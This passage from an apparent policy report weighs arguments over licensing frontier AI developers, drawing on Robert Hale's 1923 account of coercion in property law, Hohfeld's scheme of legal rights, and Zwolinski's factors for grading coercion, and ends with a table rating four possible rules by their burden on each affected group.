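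Law & Liberty applies the argument to licensing. An agency can hardly know what a model will be like before anyone has trained it, since even ChatGPT's creators were surprised by what it could do. Detailed rules will soon be out of date, and investors will not know what a vague standard, such as one forbidding unsafe research, allows. Events in 2026 gave this some support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that the federal government was in effect licensing models, and that "the administration itself does not seem to know" what would satisfy it.

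The essay's case for waiting has held up less well. In 2023 it argued that any existential threat from AI was not imminent, so regulators should wait until they knew more. That argument depends on how AI develops. The software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found look a lot like the concrete, near-term threat for which permissionless innovation makes an exception, though they are not evidence that AI will escape human control, which was the essay's subject.

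### When an error cannot be undone

Some opponents of regulation accept that AI is dangerous and still think that freedom is the best protection, although people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* appeared in Open Source Defense's newsletter, which supports gun rights, after Anthropic's Fable model had been unavailable to the public for 20 days in 2026. It argues that as technology becomes more dangerous, the right to bear arms becomes a better model for technological freedom than the right to free speech. On this view, dangerous tools should be spread widely, and their good uses will counter the bad ones.

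The comparison to gun ownership gives frontier developers limited support against licensing. American federal law generally lets people own guns without a license but requires one to manufacture or sell them as a business, and a frontier developer is more like a manufacturer than a gun owner. A frontier model might also enable one person to kill more people than they could with a gun.

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) presents an argument against liberty that he calls hard to answer, though he had not previously thought there were any very strong ones. As technology advances, he argues, people can do more with less money and skill, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. Eventually one person might be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody would want to. If humanity could otherwise expect 100 trillion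 future lives, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

Huemer doubts that defenses would solve the problem, because destroying things usually takes fewer resources than protecting them. He also doubts that controlling only the most dangerous technologies would be enough, since nobody can foresee them all. The remaining option is constant monitoring of everyone, including officials, and he asks his readers for a better idea. He thinks targeted control has worked so far because there have been few such technologies, with nuclear weapons the main example. Licensing a handful of frontier developers would be a targeted control, so his argument supports it only while dangerous models remain hard to build.

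Higher stakes do not make officials any better at telling dangerous models from safe ones, however. A simplified calculation shows how the two problems interact. Let *p* be the share of models that would cause a catastrophe if released, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *B* the benefit of a safe model. Suppose the agency refuses a dangerous model with probability *d* and a safe one with probability *f*. Its refusals do more good than harm if

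*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous, and a catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as a safe model does good. For licensing to do more good than harm, the agency then has to be about ten times as likely to refuse a dangerous model as a safe one. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm, refusing models at random would do about as much good as harm. Above that point random refusals would do some net good, but banning every model would do more. So if officials can only guess which models are dangerous, either no licensing or a complete ban would be better than licensing.

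The argument from ignorance therefore still applies when errors are irreversible. Supporters of licensing need evidence that the agency's tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones, although the tests need not be as accurate when the possible loss is greater. The calculation also leaves out delay, which can cause irreversible harm. Law & Liberty suggests that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as an asteroid strike.

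### Licensing and nationalization

Thierer's most extensive recent attack on government control is mainly about ownership. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the R Street Institute in June 2026, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in some of them. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He argues that both would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and uses deserve support. He notes that the administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

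In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add that a government with shares in some AI companies would have a financial interest in their success while regulating their competitors.

That conflict of interest is a good argument against government ownership, but a licensing agency that owned no shares would not have it. Thierer's claim that nationalization would bring licensing with it does not show that licensing would lead to nationalization. Reason reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal program would have to recommend ways of dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", which is some reason to suspect a connection. But Congress could pass a licensing law without that clause.

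Thierer has better evidence against licensing in the same essay, though he uses it to show what officials might do with AI companies they partly owned. He writes that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and the jokes of late-night hosts. The government could do this without owning the stations because it licensed them under a standard, "the public interest", vague enough to cover almost any complaint. An AI license with an equally vague standard would invite the same abuse.

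*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further than licensing. It would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object to the open-ended pause and to prison sentences of up to 20 years. They also note that Sanders wants to fund public programs from the profits of an industry he is trying to restrict.

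Thierer does not oppose every rule. He suggests broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations" as alternatives to government ownership, though no follower of Rothbard could accept either alternative.

### Libertarians who accept some control

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and opposes almost all AI regulation. He makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as a devastating cyberattack. His reasons, given in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, include that catastrophes are very bad, that protecting people from attack is one of the main reasons to have a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, Ball writes, a company worth $800 billion could not pay for it, since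 its entire value would cover only 16 percent of the loss.

This is a serious problem for Friedman's plan to rely on existing law, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suing whoever misused the model would help even less, a point Ball made in an interview with 80,000 Hours by joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda over a pandemic.

Ball's fourth reason is that national security agencies will try to control frontier AI once they understand what it can do, so people who distrust the state should help set the limits now. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the developers. Open Source Defense treats claims that such control is inevitable as an excuse for giving up freedom that companies could defend in court. Even if Ball's prediction is right, it does not show that government control is justified, but it does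 mean that people who defeat a limited law might end up with unlimited informal control.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute came close to that conclusion after the federal interventions of 2026. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) considers pre-approval like the Food and Drug Administration's deeply flawed, but thinks informal review may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that defines its powers. He asks Congress for a system with clear limits that covers only significant risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball worries that "regulation invites path dependency", so that a badly chosen rule may be hard to remove.

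Property rights can even support an argument for control. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares (2023) argues that a company commits "an indirect form of probabilistic theft" when it puts other people's lives and property at risk without being able to pay for the damage. Nobody could collect on ordinary insurance after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the company would have to pay people in advance for the risk. A commenter sympathetic to libertarianism replied that somebody would have to decide how large the risk was, and that officials could use this discretion to punish activities that ought to thrive in a free society.

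## Robert Hale's reply: the AI industry already rests on state coercion

The property argument against licensing begins with a company that owns its machines and an official who threatens it. Robert Hale, who taught at Columbia University, would have replied that the state had already threatened everyone else to keep them away from the machines. If he was right, a defender of licensing can admit that a license law is coercive and still deny that it brings coercion into an industry that had none.

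### What Hale argued in 1923

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another, prevent destruction and deception, enforce contracts, regulate monopoly prices and run a few things like lighthouses, but otherwise mostly leave industry alone. Epstein (1999), a law professor who himself defends laissez-faire, writes in *The Assault that Failed* that people now remember Carver's book only for Hale's harsh criticism of it.

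Hale argued that when the government protects property, it forces everyone else to leave the thing alone unless the owner consents. Carver thought the government was merely stopping people from using force against the owner. Hale replied that any lawyer could have corrected him, because the law also forbids people to use the owner's things peacefully without consent.

The owner can lift that prohibition for a particular person, and can charge for doing so. In one of Hale's examples, a buyer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law won't let him eat them otherwise. His larger example is a worker with no money. Property law forbids this man to eat any food that exists, since all of it belongs to somebody, even though no law forbids eating in general. He can't grow his own because somebody owns the land, and can't manufacture goods to sell because somebody owns the equipment. So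 he works for an employer, and Hale concludes that the law coerces him into it "under penalty of starvation".

Workers and customers also have power over employers, because workers can refuse to work and customers can refuse to pay. Hale calls these refusals coercive too. An employer who pays high wages because he is afraid that his workers will leave is submitting to their will. OpenAI's board faced this pressure in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. Hale thought that nearly all incomes arise from pressure of this kind, and he described income as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons".

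Hale did not mean this as an accusation. He thought people were reluctant to see coercion in ordinary bargaining because they assumed that whatever is coercive ought to be illegal. He also noticed that they demand a special justification only for conduct they call coercive, a demand very close to the third premise of the liberty objection. He complained that their judgment then depends on which conduct they happen to call coercive.

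Hale tried several ways of applying it more carefully. Suppose a driver tells a pedestrian that for a thousand dollars he will take care to steer around him. The driver is offering to do something helpful, but most people would call it a threat, probably because he already has a duty to take care. If coercion means getting something by threatening to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and there is no point in asking whether a particular one does. If the duty is moral instead, the definition has the same drawback as Wertheimer's, because calling the pressure coercive already assumes it is wrong. Hale decided to use the word without any moral judgment.

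### The symmetry thesis

Hale then considers taking control of a factory from its owner and giving it to public officials, or to an organization that the workers elect. He says this would "neither add to nor subtract from the constraint" that people exercise with the government's help, because it would only transfer the power to different people. He extends this claim, the symmetry thesis, to whole economies and denies that either Carver's system or communism would be freer than the other, in the sense of involving less coercion by other human beings.

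He limits the thesis in the same passage. A transfer of power might leave people with more "actual power of free initiative", or with less, depending on the facts. Traffic police, for example, constrain drivers but make it easier for the average person to get around. The thesis does not imply that all legal systems are equally good or leave people equally able to do what they want.

This is still a strong claim, because we can't know that the total amount of coercion has stayed the same without some way of adding it up, and Hale does not offer one. The factory example is plausible anyway because the workers still have to obey a manager and strangers still have to stay outside the gate. The effect on the total is much less obvious when a new law leaves the owner in charge and adds a prohibition, as most rules for frontier developers do.

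However, a defender of licensing can answer the third premise without the symmetry thesis by showing that "leaving a frontier developer alone" means continuing to restrain other people for its benefit.

### The legal rules that frontier developers rely on

A model's weights are files that anyone with access could copy, so their value to the developer depends heavily on the law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American company can sue a person who obtains its secrets by improper means. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into the servers that hold them. These laws restrain employees, hackers and competitors for the benefit of the developer and its investors, though they do not stop a competitor from training a similar model independently.

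Contracts restrain the people who agree to them. Leading developers make customers promise not to use a model's output to train a competing model, and they make engineers promise to keep secrets. Courts enforce both promises. But California's courts refuse to enforce most agreements that forbid an employee to join a competitor, which strengthens workers' position against their employers. An engineer there can quit and immediately join a rival, as long as he or she doesn't take the model weights.

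Copyright restrains people who would copy a developer's software, but it also restrains the developer from copying books and articles, to protect their authors and publishers. To train models on such material without permission, developers rely on exceptions, mainly fair use in the United States and the text and data mining rules in the European Union. Where an exception applies, a court will not help an author stop the copying, so developers benefit from the state's refusal to protect the author's work as well as from its protection of their own.

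Limited liability restrains people whom a developer has injured, for the benefit of its shareholders.

Data centers need land and a lot of electricity. The law of trespass keeps strangers out of the building, as it does for any owner. A new power line may have to cross farms whose owners object. In most American states, a utility can take a strip of their land by eminent domain if it pays compensation. The law then restrains the farmers for the benefit of the utility and its customers, which may include a data center.

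Export controls are the least like ordinary property law. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, under rules it has revised several times. The controls restrain chipmakers such as Nvidia, which want to sell their own products to willing buyers, and deprive Chinese developers of computing power. The government justifies the controls on national security grounds, but American developers also benefit when their rivals have fewer chips. A developer that opposes licensing because it interferes with peaceful trade cannot consistently welcome these controls.

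### One set of weights before and after a license law

In 1913, the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld published a scheme that separates the different things lawyers called a "right", which makes it easier to see what a new law changes. If a developer has a *claim* that an engineer not copy its weights, the engineer has a *duty* to the developer not to copy them. A person has a *liberty* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, as an owner does by giving a visitor permission to come in.

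Suppose a developer has trained a model, keeps the weights secret and wants to sell access. Congress then passes a law requiring a license for release.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The developer has a claim against outsiders, who have a duty not to steal them | No change |
| Releasing the model | The developer has a liberty to release it | The developer has a duty to the state not to release it without a license |
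| Letting outsiders use the weights | The developer has the power to permit this and a liberty to use that power | The developer keeps the power, but has a duty not to use it without a license |
| Lifting the developer's duty | There is no duty to lift | The agency has the power to lift it by granting a license |

The third row shows why Hohfeld separated powers from liberties. If the developer illegally posted its weights online, it would be using a power that it had no liberty to use. It could be punished, but the weights would no longer be secret, so trade secret law would no longer keep outsiders away from them.

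Hayek wanted anyone who met a licensing law's published conditions to be able to demand a license in court. Under a law like that, the developer would also gain a claim against the agency. If officials could refuse at their discretion, the developer could apply for a license but would have no right to one.

This example does not fit the symmetry thesis. The developer has a new duty, outsiders have the same duty as before, and nobody has lost one. A customer who used to need only the developer's consent now needs the agency's as well. Nationalization would fit the thesis better, because customers would need the government's consent instead of the developer's. A law that made the developer share its weights with universities would also fit better, because the developer would lose a claim and the universities would gain a liberty.

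The license law also gives the public some protection. Before the law, people whom the model endangered had no claim that the developer keep it off the market, and now the state has that claim on their behalf. But a company that endangers people coerces them, even in Hale's broad sense, only if it uses the danger to make them do something. The law therefore adds some coercion to reduce a risk, and its supporters have to show that the reduction justifies the added coercion.

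Hale's reply is also weaker against a developer that gives its weights away. It still needs the law to protect its chips and buildings, but it does not ask the state to keep outsiders away from the model. Yet a release license might burden it more than its competitors, because an agency would have good reason to be strict about a release that nobody can reverse.

### Closed doors and missing money

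Isaiah Berlin, whose idea of negative liberty underlies the third premise, thought that poverty leaves people's freedom intact and only reduces their ability to use it. G. A. Cohen argues in *Freedom and Money* that poverty reduces freedom itself, even if freedom means only the absence of interference by others.

Cohen imagines a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to board the train, but the conductor will put her off. If she tries to take a sweater from the London department store Selfridge's without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. Money would remove this interference, so having it would make her freer. Cohen concludes that a distribution of property simply is a distribution of rights to interfere with people.

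Berlin sometimes wrote as if only government interference limited freedom. Cohen replies that a passenger the airline turns away for having no ticket is just as unable to board a plane as one the state turns away for having no passport. He adds that in a law-abiding society, private barriers usually hold only because the state is ready to support them.

The same comparison works for access to an AI model. One small firm cannot use a model because the agency has not licensed its release, and another cannot use a licensed model because it costs too much. Neither firm can log in, and either would break the law by hacking past the login page. On Berlin's view, only the missing license takes away freedom, while on Cohen's view the price does too.

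Cohen does not need Hale's claim that the total stays constant. He thinks every society gives people some freedoms and denies them others, so nobody can condemn a society merely because some of its people are unfree to do some things. He also thinks taking a freedom from one group can increase another's freedom. Berlin had praised Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal as a compromise between liberty and economic security. Cohen denied that it had sacrificed freedom overall, because poor people who gained money could now do things that others would previously have stopped them from doing. A similar defense would apply to a law that made developers give university researchers cheap access. It would not apply to a release license, at least not directly, because a license doesn't let anyone use a model they could not use before.

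### Who uses Hale now

Hale has admirers today on both the left and the right. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), Zwolinski names the Law and Political Economy movement, a group of progressive legal scholars, and "post-liberal" conservatives such as the journalist Sohrab Ahmari. He says both see Hale's argument as a case against capitalism. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, observes that worries about private power used to come mainly from the left and are now more common on the right, probably in part because many large companies have taken up left-wing causes.

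Ahmari's 2023 book *Tyranny, Inc.* claims that the market economy lets "the asset-owning few" coerce everyone else, according to a review in Commonweal. The theologian Peter Leithart calls Hale's essay the theoretical heart of Ahmari's analysis. Reason objects that by the book's logic an employer who expects people to arrive on time is as guilty of coercion as a bank robber. Hale would have agreed that both coerce people but denied that this makes the employer guilty of anything. The word "tyranny" adds the condemnation that Hale deliberately left out, so Ahmari needs a separate argument for it. Zwolinski also objects that a concept that applies to everything cannot pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

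Other writers use the argument to answer complaints about government. Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2015), in *Optimal Abuse of Power*, argues that the founders of the modern administrative state feared abuse by private businesses, acting under the old common law, as much as abuse by officials. He concludes that a government should tolerate some abuse of its own power to achieve other goals. In a 2022 essay he added that somebody's power settles every public question, since landlords, personnel departments and social media companies can all call on the law to enforce their decisions.

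National Review's *'Who Decides?' We Do, through Our Institutions* (2022) replies that Vermeule is right about this but draws the wrong conclusion. It argues that what matters is how widely power is spread. People can change jobs or log off, and private institutions have different aims, whereas a state with unlimited power can follow people anywhere. The point applies well to AI. A startup that one developer turns away can try another, but a developer that cannot get a license has no other agency to apply to unless it moves abroad.

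Using Hale's argument to answer complaints about regulation is closer to what he meant than using it to attack markets, and it is more useful in the debate over licensing. But it cannot show that a license law is a good idea, as Hale himself recognized. He found "much force" in Carver's view that the government would probably direct industry worse than the market does, even if the market does it imperfectly. Carver's view is close to Hayek's later argument about what officials cannot know, and Hale's analysis of property does not refute it.

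### What defenders of property can answer

One answer is the natural-rights view that the law recognizes property rather than creates it. In *Natural Property Rights*, Claeys (2025) defends a version in which a just legal system protects and organizes people's prior rights to use resources. According to *To Have and Have Not* in the Claremont Review of Books, the theory covers land, water and intellectual property. It might therefore cover model weights too.

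A theory of natural rights may justify the police in arresting a thief, but they still use force to do it, so Hale's point holds. The theory also justifies some of the industry's legal supports better than others. A natural right to chips that one has paid for is easier to defend than a natural right to limited liability, which protects shareholders from people their company has injured. Export controls override the chipmakers' own property rights. It is also hard to derive from natural rights how long a copyright should last, or whether training a model on a novel infringes it. A developer that relies on natural rights would therefore need another defense for much of what the state does on its behalf.

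Law professor Richard Epstein gives a different answer in *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (Cato Unbound, 2007), where he defines coercion as a threat to use force for some conscious end. He argues that refusing to deal with someone is not coercion, because if it were, turning down an offer would be coercive and no transaction would be voluntary. Rothbard makes a similar point in Mises Daily, distinguishing in kind between nagging one's spouse and using violence to stop the nagging. Epstein accepts that a law against theft is coercive but thinks it is justified because it prevents private force. He also thinks enforcing contracts is justified because it makes more voluntary exchange possible. A minimum wage law fails his test because it threatens people who were willing to trade. A license law does the same to a developer and its customers, although Epstein's test would allow it if the gains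 to other people were large enough.

Hale's objection to Carver applies to this argument too, and it is stronger for model weights than it was for peanuts. Someone who takes a bag of peanuts leaves the owner without it, while an engineer who copies a developer's weights uses no force and leaves the developer with the original. The developer loses its advantage over competitors. Epstein could reply that protecting this advantage encourages investment and leads to more trade. But that defends trade secret law by its results, and a supporter of licensing can defend a license law the same way, by citing the catastrophes it might prevent.

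Hale's broad use of "coercion" hides the difference between keeping people away from someone else's things and telling them what they may do with their own. An outsider who cannot have the weights is no worse off than if the developer had never trained the model, but a developer that cannot release its model may lose most of what it spent. This difference matters most for things that would not exist without the developer, such as the weights. It matters less for land and electricity, which other people could have used if the developer had not.

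Suppose Congress repealed all its fines for AI companies and denied trade secret protection to any model whose developer had no license. Unlicensed companies could still train and release whatever they liked, but the courts would not help them if an engineer stole the weights. The philosopher Liam Murphy considers a similar case in Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007). A government that enforces labor contracts only if they pay at least a minimum wage still helps employers more than if it enforced none, so on one reading of Nozick it has not coerced them. If Claeys is right, however, a government that stopped protecting a company's property would be failing in its duty. Murphy thinks that such disputes are about what rights people have, and that arguing over the word "coercion" hides this. A large developer would almost certainly rather pay the $1 million fine in California's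 SB 53 than lose legal protection for its weights, even though only the fine looks like a threat.

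## Whether it matters that coercion is everywhere: grading restrictions by their weight

Some of Hale's admirers use his argument to condemn markets, and others use it to excuse regulation. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, May 2026), Zwolinski argues that these two uses undermine each other. If every arrangement is coercive, then coerciveness counts against both license laws and markets or against neither.

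Zwolinski would replace Hale's concept of coercion with one that comes in degrees. People would admit that most laws coerce somebody, and then argue about how much each case matters. That would support the milder version of the objection's third premise, that heavier interference needs a stronger reason.

### Kidneys and baselines

Zwolinski points out that the right to keep one's own kidneys has the same structure as the property rights that Hale called coercive. The police will stop a dying patient from taking someone else's kidney, and the owner can refuse to give it up. By Hale's reasoning, the owner is coercing the patient, and a woman who refuses sex is coercing the man she turns down. Zwolinski thinks these conclusions are so hard to accept that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

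A defender of Hale could say that he may have meant his argument to cover only powers that the law creates, since his essay says that workers' power to withhold their labor is "neither created nor destroyed by the law". Zwolinski answers that Hale calls withholding labor coercive in the same passage, and that modern states protect bodies even more forcefully than property. He adds that exempting "natural" powers requires a moral judgment about which exclusions are legitimate, and Hale wanted to avoid such judgments.

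Zwolinski traces the problem to what he calls "baseline nihilism". Wertheimer compared a proposal with what its recipient was owed. Hale, as Zwolinski reads him, compares people's options with those they would have under some other set of rules, no matter which. But every arrangement leaves somebody with fewer options than they would have under another. Private ownership of AI chips shuts out people who want to use them, and public ownership would stop buyers from using chips as they pleased. Combined with the symmetry thesis, this implies that there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea.

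### What Hale could answer

Hale could accept the conclusion about kidneys, which shocks mainly people who hear "coercion" as an accusation. Zwolinski expects this reply and says it makes the concept useless for criticizing anything. That is less of a problem for Hale than for Ahmari, because Hale was criticizing the habit of demanding a special justification only for conduct that people label coercive.

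That habit had legal force in 1923, when the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., as an interference with freedom of contract. Barbara Fried, who wrote the main study of Hale's thought, considers his argument probably "largely tactical", a way to remove such constitutional obstacles. Zwolinski agrees that it had real force in that role. Once people stop contrasting a free market with coercive laws, they have to compare the effects of each, as Hale wanted.

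People still use the word "coercion" selectively. In 2006, 659 economists signed a statement in favor of raising the minimum wage, and the economist Daniel Klein asked them whether the minimum wage law was coercive. He reports in Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007) that more than half of the 95 who replied said it was not coercive in any significant sense. He asked only supporters of the policy, so the survey doesn't show what economists in general think. The result fits Hale's suspicion that people avoid the word for laws they like, although some of these economists may have thought the law was coercive to a degree too small to matter.

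Hale also drew more distinctions than Zwolinski suggests. He called paying for peanuts a trivial case of coercion and working at a disagreeable job for low pay a more significant one. He noticed that an employer's threat to withhold wages works better when other jobs are hard to find. He also distinguished coercion from people's actual power to act, so he could prefer Sweden to North Korea, though not on the ground that Swedes face less coercion. But these are scattered remarks, and he gave no method for weighing one restriction against another.

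### Zwolinski's three factors

Zwolinski separates the question of whether there is coercion from the question of how much it matters. The first is factual. Coercion occurs when human agents restrict someone's options using power that an institution backs. A landslide that blocks a road coerces nobody, but a zoning law that blocks it does. How much the coercion matters is a moral question, and he proposes three factors for answering it:

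- the importance of the options that the restriction closes
- the alternatives that remain
- the directness of the compulsion, which is greatest when one person takes control of another's body and slight when a general law of property keeps strangers off a field

A worker in a town with one employer, dangerous conditions and wages barely high enough to live on suffers serious coercion by this standard. A worker with several decent job offers and unemployment insurance suffers much less, even though he still has to work for somebody. Zwolinski also applies the factors to regulation. He thinks workplace safety rules relieve workers of a serious form of coercion by imposing a lesser one on employers. He is much more critical of occupational licensing that keeps poor people out of a trade, because it closes off a way of earning a living and gives them nothing in return.

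One reader of Zwolinski's own summary, also called *Are Markets Coercive?*, objected that his definition leaves out an ordinary robber, who has no institution behind him. The objection is fair but hardly affects the debate about licensing, where the coercer is always an institution.

The kidney case is harder. Zwolinski admits that his definition counts refusing to donate a kidney as coercion, but he wants to say that this coercion matters very little. Yet the patient may die and has no alternative, so two of the three factors make the refusal look serious. To avoid this result, Zwolinski has to compare the refusal with what would happen if people could take kidneys by force. He makes a similar comparison when he defends bodily rights in general, and it is reasonable. But it also means that we can't judge a restriction only by how heavily it falls on the person restricted.

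### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Zwolinski takes part of his framework from the philosopher Michael Garnett, who argues in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) that people use "coercion" for two different things. One is a wrong, which can invalidate a contract or excuse what the victim did. The other is something bad in a person's life, which may not wrong that person.

Suppose two customers urgently need medicine, and each pays a pharmacist $50. One pharmacist runs a private shop and charges a reasonable price. The other works for a public service that is supposed to supply the medicine free, and demands the $50 as a bribe. Neither customer has much choice, but only the corrupt pharmacist wrongs anyone, because his customer already had a right to the medicine. Garnett therefore accepts a rights-based definition of coercion as a wrong, as Wertheimer did.

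In Garnett's account, coercion is bad because it subjects a person to a foreign will. This happens when I act because I see no tolerable alternative, someone else has arranged this to make me act, and I don't share that person's aims. In one of his examples, a man who often drives drunk stops because a new law threatens him with a fair penalty. The law doesn't wrong him, but he now obeys other people to avoid punishment. A fair licensing law could affect a developer in the same way.

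This helps with the ambiguity in the four-premise objection. A critic who shows that a license law is coercive in the sense of being bad has shown that legislators need a reason for it, perhaps a modest one. Garnett finds this idea in the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who dismissed natural rights as nonsense but thought that every law was coercive and to that extent an evil. To demand a much stronger reason, the critic has to show that the law wrongs the developer.

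Zwolinski describes Garnett's "bad" as a restriction of freedom or autonomy. This is imprecise, because Garnett denies that losing options is what makes coercion bad. He imagines a prisoner who is terrified of life outside and escapes during a riot only because another inmate threatens to beat her up if she stays. The inmate coerced her, even though she has far more options after escaping.

The size of a penalty therefore matters differently for AI companies, because it affects how easily they can defy the threat. Garnett thinks that a trivial threat, such as one to pour away someone's tea, doesn't subject that person to a foreign will at all, because he can easily defy it. A large developer might defy the fines in SB 53 nearly as easily, though not the daily fines in the FRONTIER Act.

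The company's aims matter too. If it would test its models anyway, for the same reasons that officials require testing, the officials are not subjecting it to a foreign will. This may be true of Anthropic under some of the rules Amodei has requested, but it would not be true of a competitor that thinks the tests are a waste of time.

Garnett is also describing what makes a human life go worse, which applies to a company's founders and engineers but not to the company itself. A ban on training could end the work they have devoted their careers to.

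### Measuring lost freedom

Weighing restrictions assumes that some take away more freedom than others. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer defends this idea in a way that resembles Zwolinski's. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he holds that whether someone has a particular freedom is a matter of fact, but that measuring their overall freedom requires some value judgments. It is a fact that a law forbids a company to release its model, but saying that this law takes away more freedom than a reporting duty also requires considering how much releasing a model matters.

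Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, thinks freedom should be measured without considering the value of people's options. He tells Costella (2021) in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that liberals care about freedom as such, not only about what each particular freedom is good for, so they need to know how much freedom people have, whether or not their options are worth having. If "freer" just means "has more valuable options", one could talk about those values directly and stop mentioning freedom. Kramer starts from the physical extent of the actions open to a person and adjusts it with what Carter calls evaluative multipliers. Carter thinks this mixes the amount of freedom with its usefulness.

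The disagreement matters for dangerous models. Suppose a law forbids a company from releasing a model that would help people make a pathogen. Carter would say that the company loses some freedom and that the law may still be fully justified. If the measure of freedom depends on the value of the options, the company might lose almost none, since the option was not worth having. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, also argues that Kramer creates conceptual problems by sorting freedoms into valuable and not valuable, with no separate class for harmful ones.

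Carter's approach would prevent officials from denying a loss of liberty by calling the forbidden option worthless. But measuring the physical extent of possible actions won't show whether a month's delay is worse than having to show confidential test results to a stranger. Kramer's and Zwolinski's willingness to make value judgments is more useful for that comparison.

Carter also rejects Hillel Steiner's claim that the total freedom of a group never changes, which closely resembles the symmetry thesis. According to Costella's interview, Carter thinks the total can rise or fall, depending on how property rights work, how scarce resources are and how willing people are to cooperate. If he is right, defenders of licensing cannot assume that somebody else gains whatever freedom a developer loses.

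### Four rules and the people they affect

Zwolinski doesn't discuss AI. In the table below, this report applies his three factors to four possible rules, and the ratings are not his. They assume that the penalties are large enough to make companies obey.

Under the compute reporting rule, a developer must tell an agency about each very large training run. In the mandatory test, outsiders examine a model before its release, but the company may release it whatever they find. For the 30-day delay, an official chooses one finished model and orders the delay for that model alone. Under the license rule, nobody may train a model above a compute threshold without permission, which officials can refuse at their discretion.

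| Group | Compute report | Mandatory test | 30-day release delay | No training without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | Light: it can no longer keep the run secret from the agency | Light to moderate: it loses time and must let outsiders examine the model | Moderate: it can still sell older models, but rivals may overtake it | Heavy: its main business depends on official consent |
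| New entrant | Light: it has to file a form | Moderate: it has fewer sales to cover the cost | Moderate to heavy: it may have no other product and little cash | Heavy: it may never start |
| Publisher of open weights | Light: it can still publish | Moderate: testers may also want to examine modified versions | Light to moderate: it can publish a month later | Heavy: security conditions could rule out publishing the weights at all |
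| Users | None | Very light: they may wait a little longer | Light for most: they can use other models | Light to heavy: it depends on how many developers get licenses |
| People exposed to the risk | No restriction, and little direct protection | No restriction, but protection only if someone acts on the results | No restriction, and a month to prepare | No restriction, and protection if officials can recognize dangerous models |

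The established developer and the new entrant lose the same legal freedom under each rule, so the difference between them comes from their alternatives. A large company can rely on revenue from its existing products while it waits for a license, but a startup may run out of money. Zwolinski's complaint about occupational licensing applies best to the startup, although a high compute threshold would exempt most newcomers. How often licensing keeps competitors out is an empirical question.

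For the publisher of open weights, the kind of restriction matters more than its length. A 30-day delay does it little harm if it does not sell the model, and afterwards it can do everything it planned. But a license might allow it to train a model only if it keeps the weights secure. It could then build the model but not give it away, even though giving it away may have been its only reason for building it.

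A 30-day delay in releasing a new AI model affects users very differently. Someone who uses AI to write emails can easily keep using the previous version. A hospital's security staff might badly need the new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do, so the delay could be serious for them. Many users are also exposed to the risk the rule is meant to reduce, so one person can both lose and gain from the rule.

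A method that weighs only restrictions gives no weight to the safety of people exposed to the risk, because none of the rules restricts them merely because they are exposed. Existing law does restrict them slightly, since the police would remove them if they entered a data center to stop a dangerous training run. But the danger itself is not coercion by Zwolinski's definition, because nobody is using it to close off their options. He can count workplace safety rules as a reduction in coercion because a worker may have to accept a dangerous job or go without pay, but a stranger who might die in an engineered pandemic has made no such bargain with the developer.

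The stranger's protection has to be weighed as a separate reason for the rule. Two of Zwolinski's factors still help explain why it matters, since the stranger could lose his life and cannot opt out. The strength of this reason also depends on how likely the harm is and how much the rule would reduce it, which the three factors do not measure.

### Where the ranking depends on the weights

The compute report is the lightest of the four rules for every group, and it would probably remain so under any sensible weighting unless the agency leaked what it learned. The order of the other three is less certain, mainly because of how Zwolinski understands directness.

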